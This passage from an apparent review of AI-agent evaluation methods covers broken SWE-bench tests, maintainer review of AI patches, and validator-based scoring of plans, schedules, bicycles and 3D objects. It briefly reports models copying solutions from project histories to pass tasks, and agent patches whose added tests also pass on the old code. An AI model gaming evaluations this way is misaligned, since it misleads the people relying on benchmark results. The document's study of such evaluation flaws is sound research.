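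The audit began with an automatic filter that examined each task's instructions, its tests and several models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Those tasks then went through two parallel reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task in several independent passes. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code in the repository, which helped them tell a real omission from a gap that a competent programmer could fill. A researcher then read the agents' summaries and made the final decision. In the other review, five software engineers assessed each task, forming a view from the description, the tests and the human patch before looking at the filter's analysis.

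The pipeline of filter, agents and researcher classed 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. The engineers classed 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's summary figure of about 30% lies between the two. The faults fall into four categories, which cause different errors:

| Fault | What goes wrong | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests require an implementation detail that the prompt doesn't specify | False reject |
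| Underspecified prompt | The tests require something that the prompt omits and a programmer couldn't reasonably infer | False reject |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check only part of the requested feature | False accept |
| Misleading prompt | The prompt points to one behaviour and the tests require another | False reject |

A misleading prompt can also cause a false accept, if an agent ignores the instructions and happens to produce what the tests require.

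The two reviews disagreed most about low-coverage tests. The pipeline found them in 4.1% of the benchmark, while the engineers reported them in 9.4%, more often than any other problem. Both figures may be too low. When a test wrongly passes bad work, there is no failed attempt for someone to investigate, as there is when a test wrongly fails good work. Also, neither review covered the 445 tasks that the first filter had let through.

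The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit of the whole benchmark, which found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguity or narrow tests. OpenAI's count roughly agrees with this. Without the low-coverage cases, about 170 of its 200 broken tasks remain, or 23% of the benchmark, which is near the top of that range.

The true scores may not be higher than the reported ones, even though most of the faults cause false rejects. If agents could not pass those 170 tasks, the highest possible score would be 77%, so the best model, which scored 80.3%, must have passed some of them. It may have guessed the hidden requirements from the surrounding code, or it may have known them. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models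 copied solutions from the projects' histories instead of solving the tasks. Unfair tests can therefore lower a score while copied answers raise it, and we can't tell from the total which effect is larger.

### What maintainers would merge

In its audits, OpenAI checked whether the tests match the task. A maintainer also considers whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and will be easy to change later, none of which SWE-bench's tests check directly.

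METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, first measured the difference on a small scale in August 2025. For METR's *Research Update*, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The issues had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's work passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the pull requests by hand. None was ready to merge, including the four that had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't correctly implement the main feature. The staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make each of the four ready to merge. The results are weak evidence because there were few cases and the reviewers didn't maintain the projects, but they justified a better study.

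Whitfill, Wu, Becker and Rush of METR published the better study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, in March 2026. ("PR" is short for pull request, and "main" is a project's official version.) They recruited four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. These projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues.

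The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches on GitHub without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one, or which model. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The main analysis covered the 265 patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests. The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave the main reason.

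Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR also measured how often these maintainers would reject good work. It mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, but rated the average human patch as 90% of the way to being ready. METR concludes that personal judgement plays a part in the last stage of review.

METR used the 68% to put all the results on a common scale:

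adjusted score = share of AI patches accepted / share of human patches accepted

Suppose a model attempts 100 issues, passes the tests on 60, and has 34 of those 60 patches accepted. METR counts the 40 that failed the tests as rejected, so the acceptance rate is 34%. Dividing this by 68%, the acceptance rate for the human patches, gives an adjusted score of 50%. The test score stays at 60% because all the human patches pass the tests, so the gap between the two scores is 10 percentage points. Without the adjustment, the gap would be 26 points, and much of it would reflect how strict the reviewers were with all patches, including the human ones.

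Across the five real models, the gap averaged 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 points (standard error 2.7) after it. According to METR, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for noise in their decisions. The gap appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

The adjustment is sensible, but it depends on a small sample. With 47 patches, the 68% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. An acceptance rate of 34% could therefore mean an adjusted score anywhere from 42% to 62%, and METR's published error margins don't include this uncertainty. The method also assumes that reviewers judge good AI patches as strictly as good human ones. If a maintainer recognised some of the human patches, which were already part of the project, the 68% would be too high and the adjusted scores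 too low.

METR sorted the rejections by their main reason:

- **Core functionality:** the patch doesn't properly solve the problem, or it has bugs.
- **Breaking other code:** the patch causes faults elsewhere in the project.
- **Code quality:** the patch is wordy, ignores the project's conventions or is poorly written in some other way.

In the first two cases, the program doesn't behave as it should and the tests miss the fault, so better tests could catch such patches. When a maintainer rejects a patch for code quality, the tests may have correctly confirmed that the program works, and the scorer accepts the bad patch only because it doesn't check the maintainer's other requirements.

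The balance between these reasons changed from one model to the next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional faults in the patches that passed. Maintainers accepted Claude Opus 4's patches barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but more of its failures were only about quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

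METR also checked whether the tests had rejected valid patches. The remaining 31 AI patches, which covered 27 issues, had failed the tests. Among these patches, the maintainers found a valid one for only one issue (3.7%). Correcting for false rejects at this rate barely changed the results.

OpenAI's audit found serious faults in at least 16% of the same benchmark's tasks. The 1 in 27 estimate is very imprecise, which explains part of the difference. The true rate could be as high as about 19%, and METR didn't choose the 31 patches at random. OpenAI also picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, and unfair tests are more common among those. When a weak model fails a test, the patch is usually wrong. As models improve, they solve the fair tasks, and the unfair ones make up more of the tasks they still fail. A false-rejection rate measured in 2025 may therefore be too low for a model from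 late 2026.

METR cautions that the gap doesn't show the agents were incapable of producing acceptable work. They had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments and revises the patch. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The maintainers also reviewed the patches without continuous integration, the automatic tests and style checks that normally run on every pull request, because METR had to restore old versions of the projects. METR told them that the patches had passed an automatic grader. Other choices favoured the agents, such as removing leftover debugging files from their patches and telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests, the most common fault in the 2025 study.

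The evidence is too weak to show whether the gap between test scores and acceptance by maintainers was growing. Acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores did, with a standard error of 5.5, which is not statistically significant by the usual standard. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than test scores. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also now several generations old.

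### Newer models and stricter tests

Nobody seems to have repeated METR's comparison with models from the second half of 2026, so it is uncertain whether the gap has narrowed. Newer models probably write better patches, but the gap between test scores and maintainer acceptance shrinks only if acceptance rises faster than the test scores.

Some benchmark designers have tried to turn maintainers' requirements into checks. *SWE-Gate* (2026) includes tests for the extra demands that reviewers made of real pull requests. It scores these tests separately from the ordinary ones, which shows when a patch works correctly but misses what the reviewer required.

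FrontierCode, the benchmark with the adaptable tests, covers more of a reviewer's work. Lu and colleagues built it at Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin. More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks and the grading criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task. The original version, released in June 2026, has 150 tasks and combines several kinds of check:

| What the scorer checks | How |
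|---|---|
| The patch solves the problem | Run the maintainer's tests, adapted if necessary |
| The patch breaks nothing and follows the project's style rules | Run the project's own build and checking commands |
| The agent's own tests are meaningful | Run them on the old code, where they must fail |
| The patch changes only what it should | Compare the changed files and lines with set limits, sometimes with a model judge |
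| The code is readable and fits the project | Have a model judge grade it against written criteria |

The maintainers mark some criteria as blockers, meaning they would not merge a patch that failed them. Only a patch that meets all the blockers gets a weighted total of the criteria it meets. To test the scorer, each task's author tries to get a wrong solution past it, as a lazy programmer might, then writes a valid but unusual solution and checks whether it fails.

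FrontierCode grades more than a program's behaviour. In one task, the agent has to create a function for printing warnings and use it for every warning in a C++ project. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, so the patch would pass an ordinary test. FrontierCode gives it zero because, if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line of these messages would go to the new place. The objection is reasonable, but another maintainer might have merged the patch and asked for a correction later.

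In June, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reported 54.6% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 53.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on version 1.1. On version 2.0, which has larger tasks and more blockers, they scored 45.5% and 42.8%. The June and October scores can't be read as a trend, because the October post doesn't state which of the three sets of tasks the version 1.1 scores cover. A score of 54.6% would be a large improvement over 13.4% but a small one over 51.8%.

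The scores also don't measure how many patches a project would merge. In 80% of the version 2.0 tasks, the benchmark's reference output differs from the patch that the project merged, partly because Cognition's reviewers found problems in the originals. The benchmark's standard may therefore be stricter than everyday review. Cognition could check this by having maintainers grade ordinary human patches by the same criteria, as METR did. If human contributors averaged 60%, for example, a score of 45% would be only 15 points below the human average.

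Cognition also advertises an 81% improvement over SWE-Bench Pro, but its June post describes this in one place as a lower false positive rate and in another as fewer misclassifications of every kind. These are different claims, and the company has a commercial interest in both.

Another approach is to look at what happens to agents' patches in practice. On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 of these developers and compared them with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 throughout. The share of pull requests merged within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). Five ordinary model upgrades during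 the year brought no significant increase either.

Merging is a poor measure of quality here, so the result doesn't show that benchmark gains are worthless in practice. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by the developer who submitted them, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. Before developers in the upgrade comparison switched models, 94.5% of their pull requests were already being merged within a week, which left little room for a better model to raise the figure. Most of Hua's developers were accepting their own work, whereas METR's maintainers were judging strangers' work against the standards of large projects.

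Problems that appear after merging may be more informative. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by AI agents and compared them with human ones in the same repositories. The agents' pull requests had 1.62 times the odds of later needing a verified fix. For example, if 10% of the human pull requests needed one, about 15% of the agents' would. At the time of merging, the pull requests that later needed a fix looked much like the others, so reading the summary page more carefully would probably not have caught them.

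*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined patches that agents claimed would make a program faster. Of 30 that maintainers had merged, 18 made the program faster by the study's criterion, while 9 brought no significant gain or made it slower. The patches often included tests, but in 17 of 28 cases the added tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they couldn't show that the patch made any difference. FrontierCode's rule that an agent's tests must fail on the old code would automatically reject these tests.

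The closest evidence on the newest models comes from tasks other than code review. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's own index of benchmark scores.

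## Scoring plans and schedules by feasibility and a measured objective

A scorer can often check whether a plan or schedule would work and also measure how good it is, whereas a test suite only shows whether a program works. Suppose an agent schedules a week of surgery for a hospital. A program called a validator first tests whether the hospital could carry out the schedule, for example by checking that no surgeon is in two rooms at once. A schedule that breaks none of the rules is feasible. The scorer then computes the schedule's objective, a number to minimize or maximize, such as the cost of overtime. The scorer can use this number to rank feasible schedules without a model judge, even if they have little in common.

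### How a plan validator works

This method comes from automated planning, a field of AI much older than language models. Its researchers have held the International Planning Competition every few years since 1998. The competing programs, called planners, read each problem in a shared format, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL problem lists the available actions, the goal and the facts that are true at the start. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the action can happen, and effects, which change the facts.

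Abdulaziz and Koller (2022), in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, give the example of two lifts and two passengers who want to swap floors. A passenger can enter a lift only if it is on the same floor, and a lift can move only while its door is closed. The validator starts from the initial facts and goes through the plan in order, checking each action's preconditions and then applying its effects. The plan is valid if no check fails and both passengers end up on the right floor. The validator can therefore accept plans that use one lift or both, without a reference output. *Inferring Robot Task Plans from Human Team Meetings* (2013) notes that checking a plan often takes far less work than finding one.

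The 2002 competition produced about 5,000 plans, according to *PDDL2.1* (2011), which describes the version of the language used there. The organisers checked them with a validator called VAL. An earlier validator had accepted only plans with one action at a time, as Howey, Long and Fox explain in *VAL* (2004), but the new language allowed actions to overlap. VAL therefore also has to check that a lift's door, for example, stays closed for the whole journey and that simultaneous actions don't interfere.

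Even in this formal setting, somebody has to decide what counts as valid. The designers of PDDL2.1 decided that every action that starts must also end within the plan, so a plan that strikes a match for its light must also include the match burning out. They also had to allow for rounding. A problem might require an action at exactly √2 minutes, which a planner can write only as a rounded decimal such as 1.41, so VAL accepts times within a set tolerance. The same tolerance also sets the minimum gap between conflicting actions, and Abdulaziz and Koller point out that VAL can reject valid plans if the tolerance is too large.

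Abdulaziz and Koller wrote their own validator, which uses exact fractions, and gave a computer-checked proof that it follows the formal definition of a valid plan. It agreed with VAL on every plan they tried. No scorer in the earlier sections comes with such a strong guarantee. But the proof doesn't cover the problem description, so if the description omits a lift's four-person limit, both validators will accept a plan that puts ten people in it.

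In the International Planning Competition's track for planners that need not find the lowest-cost plan, a valid plan scores C*/C, where C is its cost and C* is the cost of a reference plan. If the reference costs 40, a plan that costs 50 scores 0.8. An unsolved problem scores 0. Taitler, Alford and colleagues (2024), in *The 2023 International Planning Competition*, stress that the reference should not come from a competitor. Otherwise, a new entrant that found a lower-cost plan for one problem would lower every other planner's score on it, which could reverse the order of two other planners. An invalid plan can affect more than one problem's score. In the competition's learning track (International Planning Competition, 2023), one invalid plan cancelled the planner's results on every problem of that type, and invalid plans for two types disqualified the planner.

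### ORAgentBench's formula

*ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-stage method to AI agents. Its 107 tasks come from operations research, the mathematics of decisions such as routing lorries and rostering staff. The agent gets a written brief and several data files. It has 45 minutes to write a program, which may run for up to five minutes to produce the plan. The agent never sees the validator. A plan scores zero if it has the wrong format or breaks a hard constraint.

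For a feasible plan, the scorer compares three numbers: the plan's objective O, the objective R of a reference plan, and a bound B that no feasible plan can beat. When the objective is a cost, g = R − O is the amount the plan saves compared with the reference, and W = R − B is the most that any plan could save. (The signs are reversed when the objective is something to maximise, such as profit.) The quality score is

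q = ½ · clip(1 + g/W, 0, 2)

where clip replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 2 with 2. The agent passes the task if the plan is feasible and q is above 0.4.

Suppose the reference schedule costs $100,000 and no feasible schedule can cost less than $90,000, so that W is $10,000:

| Cost of the agent's plan | g/W | q | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90,000 | 1 | 1.00 | Pass |
| $100,000 | 0 | 0.50 | Pass |
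| $101,000 | −0.1 | 0.45 | Pass |
| $103,000 | −0.3 | 0.35 | Fail |
| $110,000 | −1 | 0.00 | Fail |

A plan therefore passes if it is worse than the reference by less than a fifth of W. This margin can be very small. In a surgery-scheduling task, the reference has an objective of 111,966, and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex found a schedule at 110,194, which earned a q of 0.921. These figures imply a W of about 2,100, so a schedule 0.4% worse than the reference would fail.

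The margin also depends on the reference, because a better reference is closer to the bound and makes W smaller. If the reference almost equals the bound, dividing by W makes no sense, so the scorer divides by a tolerance instead. A plan that equals the reference then gets a q of 1 rather than 0.5. With a tolerance of 0.05%, the precision that the benchmark's instructions set for the agent's solver, a plan 0.07% worse than the reference fails, though a hospital would hardly notice the difference. Reading a low q as a bad plan, or comparing q between tasks, is therefore risky.

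### Infeasible plans and poor plans

Li and colleagues tested 14 models. The counts below, for six of them, follow from the published rates:

| Model | Passed | Feasible but poor | Infeasible or no plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 38 (35.5%) | 23 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37 (34.6%) | 15 | 55 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 35 (32.7%) | 20 | 52 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29 (27.1%) | 17 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27 (25.2%) | 18 | 62 |
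| MiniMax-M2.7 | 15 (14.0%) | 11 | 81 |

GPT-5.4 had the highest pass rate of the 14 models and MiniMax-M2.7 the lowest. GPT-5.4's one-task lead over Claude Opus 4.6 means little, since results vary a lot between runs. DeepSeek V4 Pro attempted the benchmark three times and passed 47 tasks at least once but only 14 all three times. All these models are also several generations old now.

The counts suggest that feasibility was a bigger problem than plan quality, although Li and colleagues emphasise the gap between feasible plans and good ones. Two thirds of GPT-5.4's failures and 88% of MiniMax-M2.7's occurred before quality was scored, so the strict pass mark for quality explains only a minority of the failures.

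Claude Opus 4.6 failed the surgery task because of one clash. It scheduled 34 of 36 operations and its solver reported an optimal result, but two operations in different rooms needed the hospital's only robotic scope at the same time. The program had limited how often the scope was used each day and allowed for turnaround within each room, but it did not check for clashes between rooms. A human scheduler might have fixed the clash by moving one operation, but the gate gives no partial credit.

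Another task shows why a scorer should reject infeasible plans before comparing the rest on an objective. A small factory has to fill at least a minimum share of every order. GPT-5.4 applied the minimum only to orders it chose to accept, dropped three of the 20 orders and reported a profit of 12,306. DeepSeek V4 Pro served all 20, for a profit of 11,688. The infeasible plan was 5% more profitable because it broke the rule, so a scorer that measured only profit would have ranked it first.

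GPT-5.4 had checked its own plan, but the check relied on the same misreading. This happened in other tasks too. In one, an agent's plan passed 516 of the agent's own checks but still exceeded a production limit. The plan's reported objective was better than the proven bound, which should have been a warning. An agent's own checks can catch programming mistakes, but they are poor evidence that it understood the brief.

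A feasible plan can also be poor because the agent optimised the wrong number. In a task about planning cycle routes, Qwen3.6 Plus misread how the value of a trip falls with travel time. Its program reported an accessibility score of 301 million for a plan that the validator scored at 205 million. The reference scored 216 million, so the agent's plan was about 5% worse and received a q of 0.

### Travel plans

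For trips, the best-known benchmark is *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Each of its 1,225 requests asks for a trip of three, five or seven days, and the agent searches a fixed database of flights, restaurants, attractions and places to stay. Scripts then check two kinds of constraint:

- **Hard constraints** come from the request. There are five kinds: budget, room type, house rules such as "no pets", cuisine and means of transport.
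- **Commonsense constraints** apply to every trip, whether or not the traveller mentions them. There are eight, including a sensible route between cities, no missing hotel, and no restaurant or attraction twice.

Graduate students wrote a plan for every request to prove that a feasible one existed. The researchers then reset each budget based on the cost of the student's plan, which left the agents less room to overspend.

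The benchmark reports both the share of constraints met (the micro pass rate) and the share of plans that meet all of them (the macro pass rate). The two rates can differ widely. If ten plans each break one of the eight commonsense constraints, the micro rate is 87.5% and the macro rate is zero. A simple program that always looked for the cheapest option met 72% of the commonsense constraints, but none of its plans met all eight.

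When OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo was given all the necessary information in advance, it met 80.6% of the commonsense constraints, but only 15.2% of its plans met all of them, and only 4.4% also met every hard constraint. Many plans failed because they broke the minimum number of nights that some places require. Only about a third of the plans followed this rule, so no more than that could have met all the commonsense constraints. When the model had to find the information itself, 0.6% of its plans met every constraint.

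These scores are now out of date, but researchers were still using the benchmark in 2025, for example in *Analyzing Information Sharing and Coordination in Multi-Agent Planning*. Its scoring has two weaknesses that newer models don't remove. First, GPT-4-Turbo converts the agent's plan from ordinary text into a table before the scripts run, so a conversion error can make a good plan fail. Second, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge, the commonsense rules reflect what the researchers agreed was sensible. A traveller might well want to return to a restaurant they loved, for example, but the scorer would reject a plan that included it twice.

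A plan can pass every check and still make a dull or exhausting holiday, so later benchmarks also try to measure how good the trip would be. *TripScore* (2025) checks feasibility first, then uses rules and a language model to grade the feasible itineraries on seven measures of quality and on the traveller's preferences. Its requests come from users of a web application, but it drew preferences such as pace and physical effort from a fixed list and added them afterwards. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025) starts from real users' requests and preferences, and a model grades the answers. The agent must ask to learn some of the preferences, and some requests are impossible to fulfil. *TravelEval* (2026) scores plans on six dimensions and simulates the whole trip. Other benchmarks, described in the survey *LLMs for Human Mobility* (2026), test whether places are close enough together to visit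 in sequence and whether the agent avoids fraudulent offers.

In *Trip+* (2026), agents do worse on preferences than on explicit constraints. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview satisfied the hard constraints best, while GPT-5.4 got the highest score from simulated users, at only 0.52. The simulated users are a program, so this score doesn't show how satisfied real travellers would be. *TripScore* calibrates its score to experts' judgement, which is better evidence, but an expert may not want the same holiday as the traveller. A more direct test would be to show travellers two plans for their own trip and count how often they choose the higher-scoring one.

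### Several objectives at once

Operations research tasks usually combine everything into one objective. The surgery task adds up the costs of opening operating rooms, postponing patients and running late, so whoever set those costs decided how much lateness counts the same as one postponed operation. Designers often can't agree on such trade-offs in advance. *BikeBench* (Regenwetter, Abu Obaideh and colleagues, 2025) therefore keeps ten objectives separate. Four concern the frame's weight and stiffness, and three how well the bicycle fits the rider's joints. The others are air resistance, how easy the bicycle looks to use, and how closely it matches a requested style. A design must also satisfy 40 constraints, such as having no disconnected parts.

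These objectives conflict. Thicker tubes make a frame stiffer but heavier. Crouching reduces air resistance but bends the rider's hips and shoulders. If one bicycle is lighter and another is stiffer, which one is better depends on the rider. Without knowing the rider, a scorer can only discard any design that another design beats on at least one objective and matches or beats on the rest. The remaining designs are called the Pareto front, and there may be hundreds of them.

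BikeBench scores a set of designs by its hypervolume, which is how much of the space of possible scores the set covers. Only designs that satisfy all 40 constraints count. With two objectives, the hypervolume is an area. Suppose one frame scores 0.8 for lightness and 0.3 for stiffness, and another scores 0.3 and 0.8. Each covers a rectangle with an area of 0.24, and the rectangles overlap by 0.09, so the pair covers 0.39. Adding a compromise that scores 0.6 on both raises the total to 0.48. A frame that scores 0.25 on both adds nothing, because the others already cover that area.

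With ten objectives, the scores become tiny. If each objective runs from 0 to 1, a single design that scores 0.65 on all ten covers 0.65¹⁰, or about 0.013. In one of the benchmark's two settings, GPT-5 scored 0.0086. The best method, a generative model that the benchmark's own evaluators guided toward better designs, scored 0.0195. Picking feasible bicycles from an existing collection of human designs scored 0.0151.

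The comparison put GPT-5 at a disadvantage. It was given 50 example designs with their scores and then had to write out 100 new ones, while other methods could evaluate up to a million designs along the way. An agent that could run the evaluators might do much better. The result shows that a language model can't easily guess good bicycle dimensions, but it is much weaker evidence about what an agent with engineering software could design.

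Some of the measured objectives are predictions. To measure usability, Regenwetter and colleagues showed people pictures of 200 bicycles, asked "Does this bicycle look easy to use?" and collected 10,350 answers. They trained a model to predict the share of people who would say yes. Nobody rode the bicycles, so a design that looks easy to ride could score well even if it is hard to ride.

### What the objective leaves out

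Howey and colleagues pointed out in 2004 that no planning language can express some real-world goals, which may be political, secret or likely to change. Their solution was for people to make the plan and for VAL to check whatever the language could describe. Someone who uses an agent can instead ask it for several feasible plans with different strengths and choose between them.

A valid plan can also fail because of delays. A validator normally assumes that everything takes as long as the plan says, and a planner that minimises cost tends to remove slack because slack costs money. Suppose a trip has five tight connections and the traveller has a 95% chance of making each one. The itinerary is valid, but the traveller makes all five only 77% of the time. A scorer can measure this by simulating the trip many times with random delays and counting how often it succeeds.

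The surgery task in ORAgentBench includes a version of this. Its objective covers 12 scenarios with different emergency arrivals and operation lengths, and gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. In one run, GPT-5.4 opened one fewer block of operating-room time than in another, which lowered the fixed costs but led to much higher expected costs across the scenarios. That run's q was 0.357, compared with 0.843 for the other. A scorer that counted only the fixed costs would have ranked the worse schedule higher. The 12 scenarios still cover only the kinds of problems that the task's designers anticipated.

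Constraints that nobody encoded are the hardest to deal with. *Inferring Robot Task Plans from Human Team Meetings*, which concerns emergency response teams, warns that a formal description may leave out constraints that people take for granted. ORAgentBench avoids this problem by requiring that its tasks not depend on unstated knowledge. This makes the scoring fair to the agents, but a high pass rate is weak evidence of how an agent would handle a real brief that leaves things out.

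A missing constraint also does more harm as planners get better at optimising. If the factory's validator had lacked the rule about minimum orders, the plan that dropped three customers would have counted as feasible and scored higher than the one that served everybody. A strong planner is likely to find a gap like this that a weak one might miss, because breaking the missing rule improves the objective. The highest-scoring plans therefore most need checking by the people who would carry them out.

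## Scoring physical designs by geometry, function and operation

A toaster design can look right even if it lacks the lever needed to make toast. The checks that Mallis and colleagues wrote for CAD models mostly test geometry, such as whether a hole goes all the way through a cylinder. Testing function also requires information about what the object is for, and usually requires moving its parts.

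To test both, Liu and colleagues built LMBuild, the benchmark in which agents assemble objects such as desks. The agent usually gets only the object's name and a picture. It declares the joints, materials and order of assembly, and labels each part with a role, such as "seat" or "caster wheel". It makes any new parts by combining simple solids such as boxes and cylinders.

The scorer has a 3D reference object and a sheet of facts about that kind of object, neither of which the agent sees. A language model wrote the sheets from Wikipedia and Wikidata and quoted a source passage to support each claim. A program discarded any claim whose quotation didn't match the source word for word, and a second model removed claims that were unsupported or not typical of the object. The sheet for a desk lists a work surface and drawers; a "storage subsystem" of drawers, compartments and pigeonholes; and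 a drawer that slides in and out of the frame.

### LMBuild's twelve measures

Each measure runs from 0 to 100. Most are fixed rules applied to the geometry, and only the three design measures use model judges.

| Group | Measure | What it tests | What produces the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | Connection | The parts form one attached whole | Geometric rule |
| Soundness | Collision | Parts don't occupy the same space | Geometric rule |
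| Soundness | Stability | The object resists tipping over | Geometric rule, relative to the reference |
| Affordance | Geometry | The overall shape and the main components match the reference | Geometric rule |
| Affordance | Parts | The expected components are there, in sufficient number | Retrieved knowledge, real examples and part labels |
| Affordance | Joints | The right parts can move in the right way | Retrieved knowledge, real examples and geometric rules |
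| Design | Decomposition | The object divides into sensible parts | Two model judges and geometric rules, equally weighted |
| Design | Aesthetics | The form is well proportioned, coherent and refined | Two model judges |
| Design | Alignment | The object matches the particular design in the picture | Two model judges (75%) and geometric rules (25%) |
| Realisation | Assembly order | Someone could build the object in the stated order | Geometric rule |
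| Realisation | Material | Each material suits its part | Retrieved knowledge and real examples |
| Realisation | Operation | The object does what it is for | Simulation, geometric rules and retrieved knowledge |

The collision rule is an example of a reasonable measure that can miss a serious fault. Two neighbouring parts count as colliding if they overlap by more than 1 cm³ and by more than 10% of the smaller part's volume (25% if a valid joint connects them). The score is the share of neighbouring pairs that don't collide. A desk with 20 such pairs scores 95 if one pair collides, even if that collision stops the drawer from opening.

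For stability, the scorer calculates how far the object can tilt, and how hard someone can push its top sideways, before it tips over. Suppose a desk is 75 cm high, with its centre of mass 50 cm above the floor and 30 cm inside the nearest edge of its footprint. It can tilt by arctan(30/50), or 31°, and withstand a push of 30/75, or 40%, of its weight. Both figures exceed the highest targets that LMBuild sets (30° and 35%), so the desk gets full marks for stability. The rule covers only tipping, so the desk would get the same score even if its legs were too thin to support a computer.

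LMBuild's rule for assembly order can reject practical orders. It tests each part in its final position and requires every connected group of parts to reach the ground at each step. Instructions for a table often start with the top face down on the floor and add the legs afterwards, but LMBuild would treat that tabletop as floating. Among the six commercial models tested, 48% to 68% of the assembly orders failed at some step. Liu and colleagues report that the first failure was often a floating part, such as a main body placed before its legs, so some of the failed orders may have been practical.

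The joints measure is much stricter than the collision measure because it multiplies six factors, each between 0 and 1:

joint quality = type × axis × position × range × moving parts × clearance

Suppose a drawer's sliding joint points 20° away from the expected direction and allows half the expected travel. Its axis factor and range factor are then both 0.5. Multiplying these gives the joint a score of 0.25, even if everything else is right. The scorer also penalizes unexpected joints, so adding joints all over the object doesn't help.

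The operation measure covers a list of capabilities, such as storing things in a drawer or rolling on wheels. Each capability gets the score of its weakest requirement, and the object's score is the average over its capabilities. If a drawer exists (1), has a sliding joint (1) and is within fairly easy reach (0.9), but opens only 40% of the way (0.4), the capability scores 0.4, whereas averaging the four requirements would give 0.825.

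The movement scores come from MuJoCo, a physics simulator common in robotics research. The object first stands for 0.6 seconds, and if it tilts by 20° or more, all its movements score zero. A simulated motor then drives each relevant joint towards its limit. The score is the fraction of the intended movement that the joint achieves, or zero if the whole object tilts by 15° or more. To test wheels, the simulator pushes the object for 1.5 seconds with a force equal to a tenth of its weight. The object earns full credit if it rolls 27.6 cm, a quarter of the distance the same push would move it without friction.

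Liu and colleagues compared only the three design measures with human ratings. Four volunteers rated 90 objects from six systems. The researchers calibrated the measures on some of the ratings and tested them on the rest, which covered seven objects. Across the six systems, the rank correlation between average human and automatic scores was 0.77 for decomposition, 0.83 for aesthetics and 0.94 for alignment. For individual designs it was only 0.52 to 0.64, so the measures are more reliable for ranking systems than for choosing between two designs.

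The researchers also compared the 30 systems' scores on two separate samples of 50 objects. For each of the twelve measures, the correlation between the two sets of scores was between 0.94 and 0.99. This suggests that the rankings don't depend much on which objects are in the benchmark, but a measure with a consistent flaw, like the rule about floating tabletops, would also produce high correlations.

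### Sound objects that don't work

The systems include general language models and specialised generators of 3D shapes. These five had very different strengths:

| System | Connection | Collision | Aesthetics | Parts | Joints | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrickGPT | 99.6 | 100.0 | 13.0 | 33.5 | – | – |
| Cube3D with added joints | 69.1 | 96.5 | 82.2 | 8.9 | 3.8 | – |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 86.7 | 83.4 | 40.9 | 28.8 | 16.7 | 10.5 |
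| GPT-6 Astra | 83.0 | 95.9 | 71.2 | 45.3 | 41.7 | 19.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 86.8 | 95.7 | 69.3 | 44.9 | 42.7 | 22.1 |

Claude Opus 5 has the highest scores for joints and operation in the paper's results table. The main text reports higher best scores, just over 50 for joints and in the mid-30s for operation, but the table is more credible because it matches the averages in the appendix. The paper also describes its core set as 200 objects in some places and 50 in others. These results must come from 200 objects, because failure rates such as 6.5% correspond to a whole number of objects out of 200 (13) but not out of 50.

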